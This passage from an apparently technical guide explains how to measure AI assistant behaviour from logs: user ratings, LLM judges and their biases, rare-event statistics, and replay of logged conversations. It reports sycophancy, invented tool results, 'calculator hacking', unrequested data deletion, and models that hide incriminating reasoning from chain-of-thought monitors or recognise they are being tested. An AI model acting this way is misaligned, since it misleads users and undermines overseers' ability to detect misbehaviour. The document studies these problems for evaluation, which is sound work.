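User approval also failed as a test of the new version. Before the launch, OpenAI gave it to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they used the product. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. If a model has learned to win approval by agreeing with people, that fault will raise its score on a test that measures approval.

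OpenAI's pre-launch tests on prepared data also missed the problem, because none of them measured sycophancy. In the two days after the launch, OpenAI saw from early use and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model wasn't behaving as intended. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but only if they find out it was bad.

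### Errors that users don't notice

Correcting for response rates recovers what users think of the answers, which can differ from whether the answers are right. If all 10,000 of the airline's customers rated their conversations honestly, the airline would know that 80% were satisfied. But 800 of those satisfied customers could have clicked thumbs-up after the assistant told them something false about their tickets.

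Users can report an error only if they recognise it before the conversation ends. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they find it hard to check the response. In the mouse-tracking study, the chatbots' answers rarely contained errors obvious to people new to the topic, so the workers' preferences are weak evidence of accuracy. Users discover other errors only after their rating is logged, as the airline's passenger does at the gate.

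Ratings can rank a worse assistant above a better one. If one airline assistant correctly tells customers that basic economy tickets can't be changed and another wrongly agrees to change them, the second will probably get more thumbs up, and an airline that chose by rating would pick the assistant that breaks its rules.

*Who's in Charge?* shows, with data from real use, that users can rate a conversation highly despite serious error. The paper used a model to classify more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, looking for signs that the assistant might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. Where users had acted against their own values or judgement, the share was well below average, and the conversations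 often contained expressions of regret. So users marked the conversation down when they had noticed the harm. The data don't prove that people liked the false beliefs, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more honest answer.

Feedback is much more trustworthy on what users can see for themselves. Users know best whether an answer was too long, struck the wrong tone or missed what they were asking for. They also notice when code crashes, a reply comes in the wrong language or a chart has no labels. In these cases a complaint can be better evidence than a judge's score, because it adds information that the log didn't contain.

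Negative feedback is also a quick way to find failures. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the airline's case, all 200 thumbs down come from dissatisfied customers, whereas a random sample of 200 conversations would include only about 40 with dissatisfied customers. A team with one afternoon to read logs should start with those 200 thumbs-down conversations, but it shouldn't assume that the faults it finds occur in the same proportions among the other 1,800 dissatisfied customers, who left without clicking anything.

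## Measuring tone, coherence and basic safety from ordinary conversations

The airline's log includes conversations with the 1,800 dissatisfied customers who never clicked a rating button, so a random sample of the log represents them in roughly their true proportion. Sampling works for behaviour that a reader can recognise in the text, which is why the rule of thumb is to measure tone, coherence and basic safety from logs.

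### From a random sample to a rate

To find out how often its assistant is rude, the airline could start by drawing 1,000 of last month's conversations at random. Drawing random messages instead would over-represent long conversations, which contain more messages and may contain more quarrels.

Someone then writes a criterion that readers can check by pointing to a sentence, such as "Does any reply insult, mock or blame the customer?" A question like "Is the tone good?" leaves them to decide what good means. Yes-or-no questions also seem easier for judges. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a set of conversations. On the turns where all five agreed, a judge's agreement with them was 0.93 on a yes-or-no scale and 0.63 on a graded one, though a yes-or-no verdict is also easier to match by chance. All five agreed on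 only about a quarter of the turns, and the judge did worse where people disagreed.

The criterion also needs to allow the answer that nothing was wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude, when asked to criticise every conversation, will find a fault even where the assistant behaved well.

The judge flags 60 of the 1,000 conversations. To check its accuracy, two people label some of the same conversations without seeing which ones it flagged. A random sample of 200 might include only a dozen rude conversations, too few to measure sensitivity well. The airline could instead have them label all 60 flagged conversations and 140 of the others, then weight each group by its size in the full 1,000.

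The airline can now report a rate with its uncertainty. The raw rate is 6%, and the usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015

That margin is 1.5 percentage points either way, but it covers only random sampling error. If the judge labels brisk replies as rude, even a sample of a million would give a wrong rate with a tiny margin, so the airline also has to correct the rate for the judge's measured errors.

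### Tone

To judge tone, a reader needs both the assistant's reply and the message before it. "No problem at all!" is polite when a customer has asked for an aisle seat, but callous when she has just said she is flying to a funeral.

People agree about some aspects of tone much more than others. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowdworkers and language models rate 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions about empathy. The experts agreed well on whether the supporter gave practical advice (a median kappa of 0.77) or encouraged the other person to say more (0.69). They agreed poorly on whether the supporter communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29).

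Across all the questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement was low on mostly the same questions in both comparisons. The crowdworkers were less reliable than the model, so an airline that checks its model judge against cheap crowdworker labels may attribute the labellers' mistakes to the judge.

Judging what a speaker meant is harder still. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) used a judge to sort remarks by politeness strategy, such as blunt criticism or a veiled hint. The judge matched 91% of the labels on 43 remarks where two researchers had agreed, but only 70% on 135 remarks from an older dataset of feedback on performances. The older dataset's labellers knew what each speaker privately thought, so they could mark "It was interesting" as veiled criticism if the speaker had privately rated the performance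 0 out of 3. The judge was given only the words and identified 1 of the 14 veiled criticisms. A criterion for tone should therefore be based on the wording, not the speaker's intentions.

General politeness also differs from an operator's house style. "Hey Sam, all sorted!" is friendly by most standards, but it breaks the rules of a bank that addresses customers by surname and avoids slang. A judge that does well on public politeness data may still misapply the bank's rules, so the bank has to put its style guide in the judge's prompt and ask whoever enforces the guide to label a sample. A short program can check some rules, such as a ban on exclamation marks, but a rule like "warm but never chummy" means little without labelled examples.

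### Coherence

Coherence can depend on the whole conversation, because a reply may contradict something the assistant wrote ten messages earlier. This seems to make coherence harder to judge than tone. For *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), people and a judge rated 360 dialogues with coding agents on a three-point scale. Agreement between them (kappa) was 0.70 on whether the dialogue sounded natural and 0.51 on whether it was coherent.

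*T1-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for 60 conversations with agents. The human raters agreed fairly well about coherence, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of 0.687. The judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.457 with the average human rating. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the judge's scores didn't reflect something the human raters recognised.

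A judge of this quality is better at comparing systems than at assessing single conversations. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench*, the coherence judge ranked pairs of systems in the same order as people 84.3% of the time. The airline could use such a judge to check whether coherence fell after an update, but shouldn't rely on it to assess one customer's complaint.

Narrower questions may help. The airline could ask whether each reply addresses the customer's last message, contradicts an earlier reply, or requests a booking reference that the customer has already given. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), who work at the software company Sprinklr, compared scores from humans and LLM judges on 242 retail and telecom conversations with voice agents. The average human score was between 76% and 97% of the judges' average for turn efficiency, a fairly concrete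 measure, but only about half of it for overall user experience. They compared only averages, which can hide disagreement about individual conversations.

### How an answer's style affects the judge

A judge meant to score one quality may react to another. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested for this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* by asking judges which of two answers was better, changing something that shouldn't matter, and asking again. Judges sometimes give a different verdict even when the answers stay the same, so the team counted only verdict changes beyond that normal variation.

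Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 of every 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both older judges, but at most 6 for each of five judges from 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo also rewarded padding, whereas all five newer judges tended to switch away from the better answer when it was padded. An operator that upgrades its judge could therefore see scores for long answers fall even if the answers haven't changed.

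Emotional tone still affects new judges about as much as old ones. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. On the questions used to test tone and padding, the newer judges picked the clearer answer 94–98% of the time before the rewriting and 77–84% after it. Some of this drop may reflect sound judgement, since the rewriting may have made the answers less clear.

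Very cheap judges can be more fragile. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 language-model judges cost 37 times as much as these models. But all eight typed models were sensitive to order, and giving the better answer an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

Judges also favour models from their own family. This is hard to measure, because a judge that often picks its own family's answers may be right to do so. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how different judges treated the same model's answers. In four older open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), judges gave models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave them. These judges also reversed 55% of their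 verdicts when the answers changed places.

The order of answers doesn't matter when a judge scores one logged answer at a time, but length, emotion and model family still might. Lukassen and colleagues tested only comparisons between two answers, so an operator has to check single scores itself. The operator can rewrite a few dozen logged answers to be longer or warmer without changing their content, and see whether the coherence scores change. A constant bias towards the judge's own model family won't affect a trend, but if the airline switches its assistant to another company's model and keeps the old judge, scores may fall even if quality hasn't.

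### Basic safety and rare events

A reader can usually identify openly abusive replies, threats or instructions for self-harm from the request and the reply alone. Judges can flag too much or too little of this material. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested models on single sentences and found that they often caught more than 85% of the harmful ones, but that often fewer than 30% of the sentences they flagged were harmful. By contrast, people recorded far more safety events than the judges did in the voice-agent study by Singh and colleagues.

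False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 0.05% contain a serious safety failure. Its judge is very good, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%:

| | Real failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 450 | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| Judge does not flag it | 50 | 998,500 | 998,550 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

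Only 31% of the flagged conversations are real failures, and the flagged share of 0.145% is almost three times the true rate. If specificity fell to 99.8%, perhaps because users began discussing a violent new film, the judge would flag about 2,450 conversations. The safety dashboard would then show a 69% rise in failures even though the assistant hadn't changed.

A modest random sample is too small to measure a rare failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So when a sample contains no failures, the upper 95% bound on the rate is about 3/n. An operator that reads 200 conversations and finds no failures can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1.5%, which is 30 times the true rate of 0.05% in this example. Lowering the bound to 0.05% would take 6,000 conversations without a failure.

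The same rule applies to the judge's false alarms. To show that specificity is at least 99.9%, people would have to label 3,000 harmless conversations and find that the judge flagged none of them.

Reading the flagged conversations takes less work. If people checked a random 300 of the 1,450 and found 93 real failures, the operator could estimate that the judge had caught about 450, give or take 70. The 50 that the judge missed are much harder to count because they are scattered among almost a million conversations. A random 3,000 of the unflagged ones would probably contain none, and that result would still be compatible with about 1,000 missed failures. To measure sensitivity, the operator needs known failures from user reports, expert searches or conversations written for the purpose. If these are more obvious than the failures in real use, the operator will overestimate the judge's sensitivity.

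### OpenAI's study of sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports what a company found when it measured rare safety events in its own traffic. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of mental distress and to good and bad replies, had outside mental health experts review them, and estimated how often each kind of conversation occurred:

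| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Rates can differ greatly depending on whether they are counted per user or per message. Signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common per user as per message, so comparing one company's per-user rate with another's per-message rate will give the wrong answer.

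More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of replies or advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses and agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time. If about half the responses were undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. When experts disagree, someone has to decide which view the metric should follow, as with the Thai bar examiners.

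OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly, and that it must accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. Its announcement gives no sensitivity, specificity or margin of error. At a prevalence of 0.01%, even a detector as good as the one in the table of 1,000,000 conversations would flag 90 real cases and 1,000 harmless messages per million.

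Because real cases are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen to provoke bad replies. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 followed the guides 91% of the time, up from 77%, according to OpenAI's automated scoring. OpenAI notes that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic, where it estimated a 65% fall in replies that didn't fully follow the guides. The company computed a metric on its logs, but it needed clinicians to define good behaviour and check the results.

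### Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations

Privacy makes it harder to check a judge, because employees can't freely read customers' conversations. Anthropic addresses this with a system called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same written questions about each one. The system counts the answers to multiple-choice questions, groups similar free-text answers into clusters, and drops clusters that contain too few users. Researchers see only the counts and the cluster descriptions.

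*Who's in Charge?* used this system to study almost 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, kept the 110,233 conversations that looked relevant, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated them from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Opus rated 0.076% of all the conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

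To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The team chose these conversations from those with user feedback and deliberately included many that looked severe. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations with user feedback, Haiku had discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale.

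This is useful evidence that the scales make sense, but it's too little to establish such a low rate. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that Haiku passed on. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of those as severe, these errors alone could account for the whole figure. By the 3/n rule, ruling that out would take a random sample of the conversations Haiku passed on, with at least 300 labelled as not severe and none of those rated severe by Opus. The paper's 95% intervals cover only sampling error, so the true uncertainty is larger. Its broad comparison between topics is probably more reliable. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

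Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside teams each studied about 250,000 conversations. Nobody could read the conversations, so a badly worded question could sort them into misleading categories without anyone noticing. The teams first tried their questions on the public WildChat logs, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. A calibration set should therefore come from the same traffic the judge will score.

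Anthropic's appendix recommends counting with fixed categories instead of using the size of free-text clusters to measure prevalence. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and the cluster descriptions tend to exaggerate. For example, ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". *Clio* (2024) reports that its system recovered the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy, but Anthropic warns that such figures don't apply to judgements of Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

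To test the privacy protection, outside specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results, but failed. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that this audit doesn't rule out attacks in which someone plants conversations to expose other users' information.

### Harm that one conversation doesn't show

The conversation itself contains the information needed to identify rudeness, contradictions and openly abusive or dangerous replies, so the operator needs labels only to validate the judge. The same is true of house style once the operator has written clear rules for it. Coherence needs closer validation than tone because judges are worse at assessing it.

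Experts need to define the signs of psychosis or suicidal intent before a judge can assess conversations for them. OpenAI describes other risks that become clear only over time, from faint signals scattered among ordinary messages. A question about how many tablets are in a packet may look harmless until it is read alongside what the same person wrote the night before. If the operator stores or scores each conversation separately, labelling more single conversations won't reveal the pattern.

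Some harm happens after the conversation ends. *Who's in Charge?* found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and treats this as a probable lower bound because users may never return to report what happened. An operator would have to ask users later, with their consent, to learn whether advice led them to stop taking a medicine or break off a friendship.

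## Replaying logged conversations to test a new model

Suppose the airline knows that 4% of its assistant's conversations contain a rude reply, and a vendor then offers it a newer model. The 4% applies only to the old model, as do the logged answers, tool calls and customers' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The airline can reuse some of the customers' messages to test the new model, but others depend on what the old model said. For example, when the old model misread a request, the customer's next message was a correction that a better model might have made unnecessary.

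In a replay, the airline gives logged conversations to the new model, records its answers and counts the problems before any customer sees them. Staff could write test prompts instead, but these would cover only the problems they thought of and wouldn't show how often each one comes up. Releasing the model would show that, but customers would encounter the problems.

### OpenAI's method

OpenAI calls its version of replay Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe five steps:

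1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next answer, in a setting as close to real use as possible.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a judge's prompt for each kind, and count how often the judge flags the new answers. These rates are the forecast.
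5. After release, run the same judges on real traffic and compare.

In the airline's case, a prefix might end with the customer's request to move Friday's flight to Saturday. The new model then writes a reply to replace the original one. The replay stops there because the customer isn't present to respond. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

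The last step is rare in ordinary testing. It shows whether the search missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how accurate the forecast was.

### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content or unsafe replies to vulnerable users, and most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing tool call results. GPT-5 Thinking was the judge.

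Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. These "challenging prompts" cover only harmful content. Among the rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the existing test's six misses were on extremism, where the models made no mistakes on the prompts, so the test predicted no change. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise comparison. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

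Predicting a rate is harder than predicting its direction. This table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
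| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of false claims about tools almost exactly. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. The median forecast across all the releases was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), so a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers would typically be forecast at about 15 or 7.

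A simpler forecast, which needs no replay, is that the new model will behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than this forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Replay was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and on 3 of the other 9. This split favours replay, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on the behaviours that changed, and nobody knows before release which those will be. An operator can reasonably treat a large predicted change as a reason to investigate, but these results don't justify relying on the predicted rate.

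The team registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and replaced it in April after improving the replay software but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected two errors, both of which had favoured replay. In the final analysis, replay's rates beat those derived from the challenging prompts on 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047), but the team says this result shouldn't count as confirmation. The forecasts registered before release gave p = 0.13 on the same test.

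### Sources of error

A replay can give the wrong rate because its setting differs from real use or because users' requests have changed. To separate the two causes, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The requests then matched those in real use, so any gap between the replayed and actual rates had to come from the setting. The setting caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the replay software generated answers differently from ChatGPT's own software, and has since fixed this.

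The same check on a later model gave smaller errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, reports median errors of 1.2 times for harmful content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, from the setting. But the software had changed so much that OpenAI couldn't fairly compare its forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, with what happened after release. An operator that improves its replay system should therefore keep the old version running until it has checked the forecasts made with it.

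Users' requests also change. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models, although OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones would have been a better choice.

The study's replay excluded conversations from users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, from OpenAI employees, and from business accounts. It also excluded temporary chats, API traffic, the coding tool Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. The forecasts therefore describe text conversations with consumers. If the airline made the same exclusions, its replay wouldn't show how the new model handles a photograph of a damaged suitcase.

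Replays can also miss rare failures, as any random sample can. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. That would still miss failures that depend on a new ability. For example, if the old assistant couldn't issue refunds, few logged conversations will lead the new one to issue a wrong refund.

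There is also some evidence that replay can reveal unfamiliar problems. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team later found it by running an automated search on a replay of that release. OpenAI knows of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic from these releases, so the evidence comes from a single, fairly common behaviour.

### Conversations that use tools

Replay is harder when the model calls tools as well as writing text. The airline's old assistant called the booking tool immediately. A more careful model might look up the fare class first, but the log has no result to return because the old assistant never made that lookup. The live booking system could provide the result, but a model with access to it could also change a real passenger's flight.

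OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulating model the tool results from the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A judge was then shown the real continuation of a session beside a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A judge guessing at random would be wrong 50% of the time.

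A simulated result can be realistic but false. If the simulated booking system returns "flexible" for a passenger with a basic economy ticket, the exchange will look natural, but the new assistant will be responding to the wrong fare. That may be good enough for measuring how often the assistant checks the fare before acting. To find out whether it reaches the right decision for a particular passenger, the airline has to supply the actual fare.

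OpenAI now uses these simulations to compare models before release. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge looked for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and flagged 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's. Both models ran in the same simulation, so many of the simulation's faults should affect them equally.

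The judge may have been less able to detect misbehaviour in Astra than in Sol. It relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 could therefore come from misbehaviour that the judge no longer detected.

### Whether the model can tell it is a test

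Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can spoil a safety test, since a model may behave well only while it believes someone is checking. Replay should reduce the problem because its prompts come from real users. Williams and colleagues compared real conversations with GPT-5.2, replays of GPT-5.2 and a set of purpose-built tests:

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Replay | Purpose-built tests |
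|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, asked directly, says the session is a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% on alignment tests, 0% on ability tests |
| The model's reasoning discusses how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The purpose-built tests often gave themselves away by their format, for example by posing exam-style questions or asking for a file called solution.py.

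Newer results from coding tasks are less reassuring. In the replay for the GPT-6 Astra card, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of sessions and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from a mixture of models, so the gap could be due to flaws in the simulated tools or to Astra being more likely to suspect a test. When OpenAI dropped every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness expressed in the models' reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but this check would miss any awareness they didn't express.

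### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay a company's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether the public WildChat logs could take their place. They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models and compared how often the models misbehaved with the rates in ChatGPT. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private conversations. The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and 63.9% of those predictions were right, compared with 50% for guessing.

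The forecasts were better than one might expect from such old data. The WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* date from April 2023 to May 2024 and are mostly short. About 3% of the conversations they sampled consisted of a single greeting. Errors were about 37 times as large as on other behaviours for six that they linked to longer tasks with tools, such as false claims to have finished the work. WildChat has few conversations in which a model could misbehave in these ways.

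Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference could be due to chance.

Companies can't share their logs with one another, but a public dataset allows comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 prompts from the public WildChat dataset to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any answer it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that had also been compared using Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment through artificial conversations, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.973). This may mean that everyday faults predict serious ones, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults too. The judge was made by OpenAI, one of the companies in the ranking. Replacing it with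 o3, another OpenAI model, hardly changed the order.

### Answers without verdicts

Replay supplies the answers a new model would give, but a person or program still has to judge them. OpenAI used the same judges before and after release. Suppose 20 of every 100,000 answers contain an invented fact and the judge detects only half of them. It will flag 10 in the replay and 10 in real use, so the forecast will look perfect even though both figures are half the true rate. Williams and colleagues say that their rates refer to what the judges flag and that the judges may be imperfect. An operator therefore still has to check its judges against labels.

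Labels that judge the old model's answers may not apply to the new model's, but labels that record facts about the request can be reused. When the fares specialist marked the reply about Saturday as a breach, the verdict applied only to that reply. The new model may refuse the change or agree to it in different words. But if the specialist also wrote down the reason, that this ticket allows no changes, the airline can use the note as a reference answer for every later model.

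The customer's thumbs-up belongs to the old reply too, and replay can't produce a new one.

### When users choose the model

It may seem that an operator could get customers' verdicts by running two models side by side and comparing their ratings. This can fail badly if customers choose between them. Suppose the airline offers a quick assistant and a thorough one. Half of its customers are easy to please and half are demanding, and every customer rates the conversation honestly:

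| | Quick assistant | Thorough assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-going customers who choose it | 800 | 200 |
| Share of them satisfied | 80% | 90% |
| Demanding customers who choose it | 200 | 800 |
| Share of them satisfied | 40% | 50% |
| Satisfaction in the log | 72% | 58% |
| Satisfaction if all 2,000 customers used it | 60% | 70% |

The thorough assistant scores 10 points higher with each group, but 14 points lower overall in the log, because most of the demanding customers chose it. The airline could correct for this by weighting the groups if it knew which customers were demanding, but the log doesn't record that. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a hidden factor influences both the choice of model and the score.

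*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) analyses the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The graph has five quantities: the context X (everything the model reads), the user's hidden state U, the chosen model A, the answer M and the score Y. The confounding arises because U affects both A and Y. The answer depends only on the model, the context and the model's randomness.

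The graph has no arrow from U to M because the model's response depends only on its input. It also has no arrow directly from A to Y, which assumes that users score the answer and not the model's name. This assumption might fail if an airline displayed "premium assistant" above some replies.

The remedy is a small experiment in which chance, not the customer, picks the model. Let r(x, m) be the average score in the experiment when the context is x and the answer is m. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the value of model a in context x is:

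q(x, a) = the average of r(x, M) over the answers M that model a gives to x in replay

Averaging q(x, a) over all contexts gives the model's overall value. The proof relies on the experiment assigning models at random, so a customer's hidden state doesn't affect which model answers. The model has no access to that state either, so among customers who send the same request, it doesn't affect which answer they get. The average score for an answer therefore reflects the usual mix of customers who send that request. In the log, thorough answers went mostly to demanding customers, so the average score for those answers would be too low.

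The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The experiment assigns models at random.
2. Replay produces the answers the model would really have given, and the experiment has scored answers of the same kind.
3. Given the same request, answer and hidden state, people score in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after release.
4. The user's hidden state affects the answer only through what the model reads, and the exchange lasts one round.
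5. The experiment's requests come from the same population as the ones the operator cares about.

OpenAI's 21-fold error shows how the second assumption can fail. The replay software didn't reproduce how the model behaved in ChatGPT. The fourth assumption excludes ordinary support conversations, in which an impatient customer's second message changes what the assistant writes next.

The theorem also covers only models that took part in the experiment. For those, the experiment's own average for each model would already be an unbiased estimate. Replay makes it possible to run every model on the same requests, and on many more requests than the experiment contained. A model added later needs its own trial before the theorem applies to it, so replay still requires new verdicts from users.

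The log's many scores can make the estimate less noisy, though the comparison is valid without them. Jin and Syrgkanis tested this on news summaries by 20 systems. They had a language model score the summaries, then built an artificial log and experiment from the scores. Each method recommended a system for each article, and they measured how much score it lost, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with always choosing the best system. With 20 randomised scores and a log of 2,000, using the experiment alone lost 0.0170, and combining it with the log lost 0.0128. With 200 randomised scores, the experiment alone lost 0.0121 and the combination still lost 0.0128.

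The log was therefore useful only while randomised scores were scarce. Using the log alone also lost 0.0128, which suggests that the confounding built into this test did little harm, unlike that in the airline example. In a second test, on software fixes, the best way to use the log depended on how much weight the score gave to whether a fix worked, relative to whether it was small and tidy. Jin and Syrgkanis advise operators to confirm any choice of model with a live randomised trial.

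## Hallucination: support in the documents, truth in the world and willingness to guess

An airline that has replayed its log on a new model will want to know how often the new answers contain something made up. This is usually called the hallucination rate, but people use that name for very different measures. For versions of GPT-5, TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* (2025) reports a rate of 1.4% in a measure of groundedness. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 4.5% in a measure of factual accuracy and 40% on a test of hard questions that also shows how readily a model guesses.

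| Measure | Question | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Do the documents given to the model support its answer? | A log that stores the text of those documents |
| Factual accuracy | Is the answer true of the world? | Evidence from outside the log |
| Willingness to guess | When the model doesn't give the right answer, does it give a wrong one or decline? | Questions with known answers |

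Suppose the airline's assistant tells a passenger that travel vouchers last 12 months, as the help page states. If the airline cut the period to six months last week and forgot to update the page, the answer is grounded but false. If instead the page doesn't mention vouchers and the assistant replies "six months" from memory, the answer is true but ungrounded.

### Support in the documents

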